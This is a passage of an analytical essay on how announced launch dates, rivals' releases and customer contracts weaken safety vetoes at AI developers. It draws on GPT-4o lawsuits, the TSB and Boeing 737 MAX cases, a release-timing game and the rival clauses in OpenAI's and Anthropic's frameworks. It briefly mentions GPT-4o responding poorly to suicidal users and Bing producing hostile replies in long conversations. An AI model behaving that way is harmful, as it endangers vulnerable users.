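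Kristie Carrier, whose 24-year-old daughter Alice died in July 2025, makes the same allegations in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, a later suit against OpenAI.

These claims go well beyond what the *Post* reported. GPT-4o came out one day before Google's event, but only the plaintiffs say that OpenAI chose the date because of the event. The newspaper's sources attributed the date to OpenAI's leaders as a group and did not describe Altman overruling anyone. The preparedness representative said that the team had the full support of top executives. The plaintiffs may be right, since they may have sources that the newspaper lacked, but a complaint contains one side's allegations, which the plaintiffs must prove before a court has to accept them.

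If Altman did overrule the safety staff when they asked for more time, they had no veto, so the disadvantages of delaying the launch explain only part of what happened. Those disadvantages would help explain Altman's decision, because a later launch would have let Google present first.

Some of the supporting material in the complaints is weaker than it looks:

- The Raines quote William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Saunders resigned in February 2024, so the remark describes earlier products. It does suggest that the problem was older than GPT-4o.
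- Both complaints blame the rushed launch for the resignation of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, a day later. According to the *Post*, Sutskever had already been absent from the company since November. The resignation of Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, is better evidence, because Leike publicly complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- Carrier's lawyers quote a tester who called the shorter testing "reckless". The quote comes from a *Financial Times* article published in April 2025, 11 months after the launch, about OpenAI's testing times more generally.
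- The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned evaluation into one week. The single week in the *Post*'s report refers to the preparedness tests, and the outside red-teaming had begun in March.

The lawsuits also concern a different kind of harm from the one that the preparedness team's compressed tests measured. That team looks for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, so another month of testing might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o responds to a suicidal teenager. The Raines' point about OpenAI's other tests is more relevant. They read a later OpenAI report, on GPT-5, as suggesting that the company had tested GPT-4o mostly with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100% on those tests for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but only 73.5% when OpenAI retested it with conversations of several turns. A later launch date would have helped only if the testers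 had used the time to try longer conversations, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether they would have.

The cases are still in court. A San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits, including the Raines', to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), although National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) gives the number as 12. The group had grown to 33 by December 1, 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would free it from the stricter standards of product liability law. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related wrongful-death suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful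 death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

No court appears to have ruled on why OpenAI chose May 13. If a court takes up that question in one of the cases, internal messages could show when leaders set the date, who asked to move it and what answer they got. Those messages would be much better evidence than anything now public.

### From one launch to the next

The preparedness representative told the *Post* that after GPT-4o the team had said, "Let's not do it again." More than two years later, David Robinson, another member of OpenAI's safety staff, resigned over the pace of launches. In his three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. In an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, covered in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error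 is over'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes less care than it should.

Twelve launches in three and a half years is an average of at least one every three and a half months. At that pace, a late launch can reduce the time available to prepare for the next. If the same people test both models, a two-week overrun on the first takes two weeks from their preparation for the second, which may already have its own launch date. Testers could stay permanently behind even if the company gave every launch a reasonable schedule.

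In the essay, Robinson calls former colleagues smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Robinson wants AI companies to copy the slow planning and layers of backup of nuclear power plants, so that a single human mistake can't cause a disaster.

OpenAI answered that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to Reuters. That same week, it had shelved a launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's safety tests, so it can stop a launch when a test gives a clear result. Robinson's criticism concerns the care taken over all launches, including those where the tests found nothing, and one cancelled release isn't enough to rebut it. But the criticism is one former employee's judgment of the company's culture, and the press accounts of the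 essay don't identify a launch where OpenAI overrode a reviewer's objection to meet a date.

### TSB's computer migration

Investigators have published a full account of how the board of TSB, a British bank, approved a move to a new computer platform under a deadline. No investigator appears to have published a similar account of an AI launch. In April 2018 TSB moved the accounts of its roughly 5.2 million customers off systems rented from its former owner, Lloyds. The new platform came from SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Banco Sabadell. The data moved successfully, but the platform began to fail immediately. Many customers couldn't use their accounts, and TSB did not return to normal until December.

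TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate, and the firm published its report in November 2019. It found that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it.

The report traced part of the trouble to what it called a right-to-left plan, in which TSB chose November 2017 as the end date and fitted the work to it. When the work fell behind, the bank announced in September 2017 that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018. Parts of the program were as much as seven months late by then, but the new timetable added only about four. Slaughter and May criticized the board for not asking why four months would be enough.

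Testing suffered as well. The new platform ran from two data centers at the same time, but the technical tests of whether it could carry the load covered only one of them. The board also relied on assurances from SABIS that were partly about work SABIS still expected to complete. Such assurances contain no bad news, so a board that asks for reasons to stop, rather than for proof of readiness, can easily accept them.

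In December 2022 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB a total of £48.65 million for failing to organize and control the migration adequately and failing to manage the risks of outsourcing it. TSB had also paid customers £32.7 million in compensation. Such failures of planning and oversight can also occur at a company that hasn't announced a date.

TSB could also move its public timetable. It had already postponed the migration once, and it missed its target of the first quarter of 2018 by about three weeks. The directors still approved a system that wasn't ready, after a delay that was too short for the work. Postponing a launch once may make a second postponement harder, because the company then has to break the promise it made when it apologized for the first delay.

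The comparison with AI is limited because an AI company's directors would get slower feedback than TSB's did. TSB's directors were judging whether a system would work, and customers could see within hours that it didn't. A model with a dangerous ability may work perfectly and sell well for months before anyone misuses it, and the company's directors might never learn that a review had been too short.

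### What fixed dates are good for

Companies have good reasons to set dates. A large launch involves engineers, support staff, translators, lawyers and outside partners, who can't prepare properly if nobody tells them when to be ready. Safety testers need dates too. OpenAI's preparedness team could book evaluators in several cities only because it knew roughly when GPT-4o would arrive. A deadline can also end a review when more testing would add little.

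These are arguments for a shared internal schedule, and people can coordinate around a schedule that moves. If the release candidate arrives three weeks late, managers can delay the launch by three weeks and tell everyone, rather than shorten the testing period. Changing some bookings will cost money, but that does much less harm than breaking a public promise.

A better argument for a public date is that users need notice, though this argument is stronger for some products than others. TSB's customers had to know in advance that they would lose some services during the migration weekend. Businesses that build software on an AI model need warning before the developer retires it, because they have to test a replacement. Users need much less preparation for a new model that appears as an extra option in an app. ChatGPT users, for example, didn't need to prepare for the launch of GPT-4o on May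 13, 2024.

Even where users do need notice, the developer can usually give it after clearance. If businesses need a month to adapt, the company can clear the model, announce the date and release it a month later. This costs the company a month of sales, and a rival may launch in the meantime. Announcing the date before clearance avoids the delay but weakens the veto, because the company then loses more if its reviewers refuse.

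## Releases timed against rivals

A rival's upcoming launch can make a safety veto harder to use, even for a developer that has promised nothing to anyone. The rival's date isn't a launch commitment, because the developer didn't make it.

A developer can postpone its own event or pay a customer to accept a later delivery, but it can't cancel or renegotiate a rival's launch, and it often has to plan around rumors of the date. How much a developer loses by waiting also depends on whether the rival waits too.

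### The release-timing game

Suppose two developers have similar models ready, and reviewers at both want another month of safety work, which would remove the danger. A developer that waits loses $20 million in delayed sales. If only one waits, it also loses $90 million of business to the other.

One unsafe model on the market creates an 8% chance of a $2 billion harm. Two create a 10% chance, because mostly the same attackers would use either. A developer that releases alone therefore adds $160 million of expected harm, while one that releases alongside its rival adds only $40 million. If the reviewers count all the harm that their own company's release adds, the results in millions of dollars are:

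| | B waits | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | A: −20, B: −20 | A: −110, B: −70 |
| A releases | A: −70, B: −110 | A: −40, B: −40 |

A does better by waiting if B waits (−20 against −70) and by releasing if B releases (−40 against −110). B faces the same choice. Both sides do best if both wait, but each wants to wait only if the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt.

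A must therefore guess what B will do. If p is the probability that B waits, A should wait when

−20p − 110(1 − p) > −70p − 40(1 − p)

which works out to p above about 58%. A rumor that lowers A's estimate from 70% to 50% reverses the decision, although nobody has learned anything new about the safety of A's model.

The table understates how bad the outcome is when both companies release. Expected harm is then $200 million, but each company's reviewers count only the $40 million that their own release added, so nobody counts the remaining $120 million.

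Commentators more often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In this kind of race, each developer does better by releasing, whether or not the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had waited. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the developers count only 60% of the harm they add. Releasing alone then costs a developer $6 million, compared with $20 million if both wait and $24 million if both release.

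If they count only 10% of the harm, releasing together costs them $4 million each, so both would rather race than wait.

These differences determine what it would take to slow a race. In the assurance game, developers need only good evidence that their rivals will wait. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also need a penalty for any developer that doesn't wait. Developers who count 10% of the harm wouldn't want an agreement at all, so someone else would have to make them wait.

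Waiting together probably gets harder as the number of developers grows. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested a similar game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Students each picked a number from 1 to 7, and their pay depended on their own number and the lowest number in the group. Everyone earned the most if all picked 7, but a student who picked 7 while someone else picked 1 earned almost nothing. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest number fell to 1 within a few rounds. Most pairs that stayed together across rounds settled on 7.

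The experiment measured trust between students who were playing for small sums and not judging a danger. Coordination should be easier for AI developers because they can talk to each other and watch what the others do, but harder because they can win customers by moving first.

### Bard and Bing

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had its own chatbot technology but had not released a chatbot to the public. According to *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that the product "still had a lot of issues" and that Google would probably have launched a few months later in a different world.

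On February 6, 2023, Google announced its chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft held an event to present a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Only selected testers could use Bard at that point, but Google said the public would get access in the coming weeks.

The announcement turned a rival's date into a launch commitment of Google's own, and the company's reviewers still had to judge Bard.

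Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, 2023. Bloomberg reported the next month that employees who tested Bard before the launch had found dangerous advice in its answers, and that one had asked the company not to launch it. According to the report, Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, overruled a risk evaluation in which members of the team had said Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that others had shared in the decision and that senior leaders had judged a limited, experimental launch appropriate.

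If Bloomberg's account is right, the staff who wrote the evaluation had no veto, so the case is better evidence about the people above them. Those people decided after Google had promised the product and while Microsoft already had its own in use.

Hurrying was expensive too. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value on February 8, the day the press reported the error. Microsoft's progress, rather than the mistake, may explain some of that fall. Within two weeks, Microsoft limited the length of Bing conversations because long ones had produced hostile and bizarre replies.

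### GPT-5.2

Google released its Gemini 3 model in November 2025. In a December 1 memo, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, moving staff and computing power to ChatGPT and delaying other projects. According to Goldman, Altman also wrote that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

The Verge, citing people familiar with OpenAI's plans, reported that the company had intended to release GPT-5.2 later in December but had moved it up, perhaps to December 9, because of competition from Google. The model came out on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Some employees had reportedly asked for a delay to improve it (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*).

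Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, rejected this reading. She told reporters at a briefing that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Simo said that OpenAI had been building GPT-5.2 for many months and that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn points out that this would mean the model was finished before the code red. Simo also denied that OpenAI had rushed the release and said the model was safer than earlier ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

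Most of this is compatible with The Verge's report. A company can spend months on a model and then bring its launch forward by two weeks, which is easiest when the model is nearly finished. The customers may also have tested an earlier version than the one OpenAI released. The code red was not unusual either. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared others to focus staff on a single goal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

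The two accounts conflict over why the model came out that week. The Verge's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI's executives had an obvious reason not to describe a launch as a reaction to Google. Altman's memo slightly favors The Verge's account, because he promised staff the release in the same message in which he told them to respond to Google. OpenAI probably changed the release date of a model that was almost ready because of Gemini 3.

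It is much less clear that the earlier date weakened any safety review. The employees reportedly wanted time to improve the model, and none of the reports mentions a safety reviewer objecting. At the same briefing, OpenAI pushed back a planned "adult mode" from December to the first quarter of 2026 while it worked on telling teenagers from adults. OpenAI could therefore still delay a release past its announced date, at least for a feature that wasn't its response to Google.

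Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's metrics less than the company had feared, according to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push to counter Google's Gemini 3*. A company has to decide whether to hurry based on how much business it expects to lose to a rival. If that estimate is too high, reviewers will still think a veto would hurt the company as much as if the estimate were correct.

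### What being first is worth

The race to release first is easier to measure among open models, which developers publish for others to modify. Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, studied 66,935 models that people built by adapting 805 popular base models on Hugging Face. They compared the number of days between each adaptation's release and its base model's with the number of likes users gave the adaptation, adjusting for downloads.

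Each month's delay in release was associated with an estimated 3% fewer likes, a small difference. A model also had about 4.5% fewer likes if twice as many others built on the same base model came out that week. On these figures, waiting up to six weeks for a week with half as many competing releases would not reduce likes overall, which is a reason not to rush to launch in the same week as a rival.

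The method could bias the result in either direction. Liu and colleagues collected all their data on one day in February 2026, so earlier models had more time to gather likes, which probably exaggerates the harm of releasing late. Adjusting for downloads could hide part of that harm if late models also lose downloads. The study also can't show how much a safety veto would cost OpenAI or Google, because likes are a poor measure of revenue and a hobbyist's adapted model has very different customers from a company's flagship product.

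The study by Liu and colleagues also can't show whether hurried models are less safe, because it measured quality by likes. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025), on which that study was based, comes closer. It covers structural biologists, who race to publish the shapes of proteins and whose results other scientists can check against objective measures of quality. The most promising projects attracted the most competition, and researchers finished them faster but at lower quality. If AI developers behave the same way, they will hurry most over their most capable models, which also most need a careful review.

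Being first often matters little in the long run. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis traced the history of 50 product categories and found that 47% of the companies that pioneered them had failed. Google was late with a chatbot, and the early versions embarrassed it, but its Gemini chatbot had 650 million monthly users by October 2025, according to Goldman. ChatGPT was still well ahead, with 800 million weekly users.

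A company that is raising money or negotiating with a large customer might still lose a lot during a two-week delay. But reviewers who are told that a rival's launch leaves no time to finish testing have good reason to ask for an estimate of the loss and how much of it the company would win back.

### Rules that let a rival's conduct count

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have both allowed a rival's behavior to change what the company requires of itself.

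Under the April 2025 text of the framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its own safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must provide information to support that claim.

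OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's system without safeguards could raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. In the veto formula, the rival's system lowers q.

Critics of the 2025 update singled out this clause, Fortune (2025) reported. It is harder to abuse than they might fear. OpenAI has to confirm what the rival has actually done, so a rumored launch can't trigger it, and outsiders would learn of any change. But OpenAI's safeguards only have to be stronger than those of the least careful developer. If that developer has almost none, OpenAI could stay "more protective" with rather weak ones, and the only other condition would be its own judgment that overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

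When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's framework has it consider the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This passage is less noticeable than the formal clause, but it may matter more in ordinary reviews. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much this baseline affected the decision. The group could therefore find safeguards sufficient partly because a rival had already released a similar model, without OpenAI invoking the formal clause.

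OpenAI's revision of the framework, covered in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), may change this wording.

In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a Capability Threshold without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the footnote covered a rival that was only about to cross a threshold, and it didn't require Anthropic to stay more protective than the rival.

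Version 3.0, published by Anthropic in February 2026, moved the idea from a footnote to the center of the policy. It separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

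The argument that a release adds little danger once a rival has launched is reasonable when the rival's model is equally dangerous and easy to get. It is weaker when the rival's model is less capable or available only to a few vetted customers, because a second release would then give many more people access to dangerous capabilities. The clauses that make this argument don't mention lost sales. But a rival's launch makes a veto less likely to prevent harm and, at the same time, increases the sales a company would lose through a veto, so reviewers may not know which of the two persuaded them to approve a release.

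### Asking everyone to slow down

If delaying a release makes sense only when rivals delay too, one remedy is for developers to wait together. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

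The statement's signers asked for the means to slow down later, mainly in case AI systems begin to speed up their own development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down at that point. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", as Axios reported.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, answered that the companies "could just stop". In the table above, however, A loses $110 million by stopping alone and prevents only $40 million of expected harm. That holds only when a rival has a similar model ready to release, and companies sometimes do slow down alone. OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra that August while Anthropic continued (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

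The Next Web also reports an objection from the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies did. If an agreement leaves out a close competitor, its members wait while that competitor releases. How much this matters depends on whether customers see the competitor's model as a good substitute. Other critics suspect large companies of using safety to keep smaller ones out.

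On September 3, the day OpenAI released Astra, five state lawmakers who had sponsored the AI safety laws of New York, Illinois and California made a more specific request. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on developers to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify. They presented it as an addition to government action, which they expected to be too slow.

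Verification is the right thing to ask for in an assurance game because it gives each developer evidence that the others are waiting. The statement leaves the difficult terms to the companies, including what they would slow down, who would check, and what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement. It also concerns the pace of development rather than the timing of releases, so two companies could keep to the same training limits and still race to release finished models.

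### The antitrust problem

The lawmakers' statement omits antitrust law, a serious obstacle to the simplest kind of agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to release any models before March, a court might well treat the agreement as a limit on output.

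A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defense because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they said that competition over launch dates leads to unsafe models.

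Agreements between rivals on release dates also deserve suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing on when to install them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Competitors allowed to coordinate delays for safety could also delay a product that would make everyone safer, or protect an old product that still sells well.

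Even a public offer to delay a release if rivals do the same carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, over remarks on an earnings call. The agency considered them an invitation to a rival to stop competing on price. A promise to finish safety tests is very different, but a company's lawyers would probably still object if it named a date and a competitor.

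A safer option is for developers to agree on which tests a model should pass and what evidence reviewers need, while each company chooses its own launch date. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against any harm to competition. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department in advance and ask whether it would sue. A law requiring a minimum review period would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its rivals. A letter from state legislators gives no such protection, because states can shield private agreements from federal antitrust law only under a clear state policy that officials actively supervise.

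OpenAI's recent proposals use levels of capability instead of dates. In November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on a shared measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each agreed threshold, but it didn't specify the first threshold. A developer could go ahead as soon as it met the standard, so the proposal restrains competition less than a common launch date would.

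A shared measure of capability might also make the race worse. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled teams that can gain speed by taking less care, and found that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind knows that taking a little less care could put it in front. Published perplexity scores would let developers compare themselves with rivals even if they hadn't agreed to any limits, so it would be safer to agree on limits first.

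## Customer contracts, partner products and advertising

If reviewers hold back a model planned for March until May, the developer loses some sales. If it has promised the model to a customer by March, it may also owe that customer money. Although the developer can change its own plans, it can't end the customer's legal claim without the customer's consent.

### How a promise becomes a debt

Under American law, a developer that breaks a contract usually owes the customer enough money to leave it as well off as if the developer had delivered. If the customer has to pay an extra $3 million for a rival's model, the developer may owe $3 million. It often owes less, because the customer must prove the loss and take reasonable steps to limit it, and many business contracts exclude lost profits and cap damages at about a year's fees.

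Some contracts avoid arguments over proof of the loss by fixing the payment in advance, for example at 1% of the annual price for each week of delay. Lawyers call these payments liquidated damages. Courts generally enforce them if the amount was a reasonable forecast of the loss, but not if it works as a punishment.

A safety veto doesn't normally cancel what a developer owes its customers. Many contracts excuse a supplier when something outside its control, such as a flood or a government order, prevents delivery. A decision by the developer's own reviewers is within its control. The developer may therefore have to pay if its reviewers reject a model, but not if a regulator bans the same model for the same reason.

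| Contract term | What it does | Whether a veto triggers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery date | Sets the day by which the customer must have access | Yes, if the veto lasts past that day |
| Named model | Requires one particular model | Yes, even if the developer supplies an older model on time |
| Liquidated damages | Sets a payment for each day or week of delay | Yes, usually up to a cap |
| Service credits | Refund part of the bill when a running service fails | No, if the model has never been in service |
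| Exclusivity | Stops the customer from using other suppliers, or the developer from serving the customer's rivals | Not directly, but a customer who can't buy elsewhere loses more by waiting |
| Termination right | Lets the customer leave after a long delay | Only if the veto outlasts the waiting period |

How a contract describes the model can matter more than the delivery date. If it calls for the developer's best publicly available model, the developer can fulfill it on time with last year's model when the new one is held back. But last year's model won't fulfill a contract that names the new one, even if it would meet the customer's needs.

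The hypothetical developer in the veto-price example faced $80 million in penalties and $90 million in lost business. Suppose those sums come from 20 customers who each pay $40 million a year. The developer owes each customer 1% of the annual price for every week of delay, up to 10%. After ten weeks customers may leave, and six do, each costing the developer $15 million in profit. The last column gives the reviewer's threshold for a $2 billion harm, counting only these contract costs.

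| Length of delay | Penalties | Profit lost with customers | Total | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | $16 million | none | $16 million | 0.8% |
| 9 weeks | $72 million | none | $72 million | 3.6% |
| 11 weeks | $80 million | $90 million | $170 million | 8.5% |

The first two weeks of delay cost $16 million, but extending the delay from nine weeks to 11 costs $98 million. Pressure on the reviewers would therefore peak just before customers can leave, then fall once the penalties have reached their cap and the customers most likely to leave have left. A reviewer who needs 12 weeks of tests would do better to say so at the start than to ask for three weeks at a time and still be testing in the tenth week.

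### What AI companies promise their customers

Standard terms for AI services tend to promise access to a service and leave the choice of models to the developer. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, for example, define their scope as a school's use of API keys (codes that let software call a model) and other Anthropic offerings that refer to the terms, without naming a model.

The more specific promises usually concern models that customers already have. Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and Microsoft credits customers when the OpenAI models it hosts are unavailable for too long. A veto on an unreleased model breaks neither promise. If the vetoed model was going to replace an older one, the developer can keep the older one running.

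Some software companies also rule out customer claims over future products. Under Salesforce's standard subscription agreement, customers agree that their purchases don't depend on future features or on the company's public comments about those features.

Large customers can negotiate their own terms, which outsiders rarely see. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in the year to September 2026. If any AI contract names an unreleased model and a delivery date, it is most likely with a customer of that size.

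These customers may ask for firmer promises in future. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow the government every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still in court. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. A customer worried about losing its supplier might well want a guaranteed delivery date, which would make a later veto harder to use.

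The Pentagon dispute shows that a company that refuses a customer can lose far more than one contract. However, the dispute was over how the customer could use existing models, and nobody was vetoing a release.

Nobody has publicly shown that a customer contract blocked a safety veto at an AI company. Since the contracts are mostly confidential, this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. To show that it had, an investigator would need to find a reviewer who wanted to refuse a model but approved it because of what the company would otherwise owe the customer. Finding a contract with a large penalty wouldn't be enough, because the reviewers might not have known about it or might have had no objection to the model.

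### Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines

In aviation, a customer contract put a price on a safety requirement. In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for its new 737 MAX. Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each plane if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, according to a congressional report quoted by AirInsight. CBS News put the total at up to $400 million.

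The promise had an ordinary business purpose. Southwest had thousands of pilots who already flew 737s. Simulator sessions are expensive and take pilots away from their flights, so an airline in that position would want to know whether the new plane would save it money after training costs.

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically. Two of the planes crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, after a faulty sensor activated MCAS, killing 346 people on board. Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

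Investigators found that one of Boeing's design objectives was to let pilots train without a simulator, and they traced several later decisions to that objective. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed telling people outside the company that MCAS was part of an older system, because calling it new could lead to more certification work and training. An engineer later complained that managers had rejected synthetic airspeed, a system that can help detect bad sensor data, partly because it might have required extra training.

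Boeing also redesigned MCAS during development. Within hours of getting the redesign approved, it asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, so pilots flew the plane without knowing the software existed. Boeing's chief technical pilot resisted simulator training in emails to colleagues and talked airlines out of asking for it. (A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.) In January 2020, Boeing changed its position and recommended simulator training for all 737 MAX pilots.

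The FAA could require the training, and the discount wouldn't have cost the agency anything. But the contract gave Boeing's staff, who controlled much of what the FAA learned about the plane, a reason to avoid the requirement. In the veto formula, the discount gave Boeing a reason to make the FAA's estimate of q too low, without raising the FAA's cost of refusing. An AI safety committee that depends on management for its evidence could have the same problem.

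In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the crashes and the grounding of the fleet would cost more than $18 billion, far more than the $400 million discount it had tried to avoid. Even if Boeing had counted only its own losses, taking that risk would have made sense only if the chance of disaster was below about 2%. The people involved probably thought it was much lower, but they were less likely to find out that they were wrong because they were trying to keep MCAS from attracting attention.

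It is harder to say how much of this Boeing would have done without the contract, because Southwest's discount was only one source of pressure. The committee's summary, reproduced in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, emphasizes competition with Airbus's A320neo and the effort to keep the program on schedule. Boeing had also marketed the MAX to other airlines as a plane that wouldn't need simulator training.

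Boeing's handling of a different defect suggests that the pressure wasn't limited to one contract. In August 2017 the company discovered that a warning about conflicting sensor readings worked only on planes whose buyers had paid for an optional indicator. It decided to wait until 2020 to fix the warning and kept delivering planes without telling the airlines. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that about 200 of the planes in service at the time of the first crash had the fault. Fixing the warning wouldn't obviously have triggered Southwest's discount. Boeing and the FAA maintained that planes could fly safely without the warning.

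Boeing's agreement with Southwest also differs from a contract that penalizes late delivery. A lateness penalty applies whatever caused the delay, so staff can avoid it by finishing early. Southwest's discount depended on what a safety regulator concluded, so one way for Boeing to avoid giving it was to keep the regulator from seeing a problem. An AI contract would create a similar incentive if it cut the price whenever reviewers restricted what the model could do.

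### Microsoft Recall and the Copilot+ PCs

When partners build products around an AI feature, delaying the feature can disrupt their launches too. Microsoft faced this in 2024 with Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saved screenshots so that users could search them later. On May 20, the company announced Recall as a main selling point of Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computers that Microsoft, Dell, HP, Lenovo and other makers would start selling on June 18.

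Security researchers soon showed that malicious software on a user's computer could easily read everything Recall had stored. On June 7 Microsoft made the feature optional and promised stronger encryption. On June 13 it withdrew Recall from the launch and said that volunteers who test early versions of Windows would get it first. The PCs went on sale on June 18 as planned. Testers received Recall that November, and Microsoft released it to the public in April 2025.

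The computers could ship because they worked without Recall. They ran Windows and ordinary programs and had other selling points, including long battery life and several smaller AI features. A Copilot+ PC needed enough memory and storage and a fast enough AI processor, but it didn't need Recall. Microsoft could also add the feature later through a software update, so manufacturers didn't have to change or take back any machines.

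When Microsoft withdrew Recall, it and its partners therefore lost one feature and had to change some of their advertising. If the PCs had needed Recall to start up, they would have lost the whole launch. Similarly, when an AI developer withholds a new model, partners whose products can run on an older model lose less than partners whose devices do nothing without the new one.

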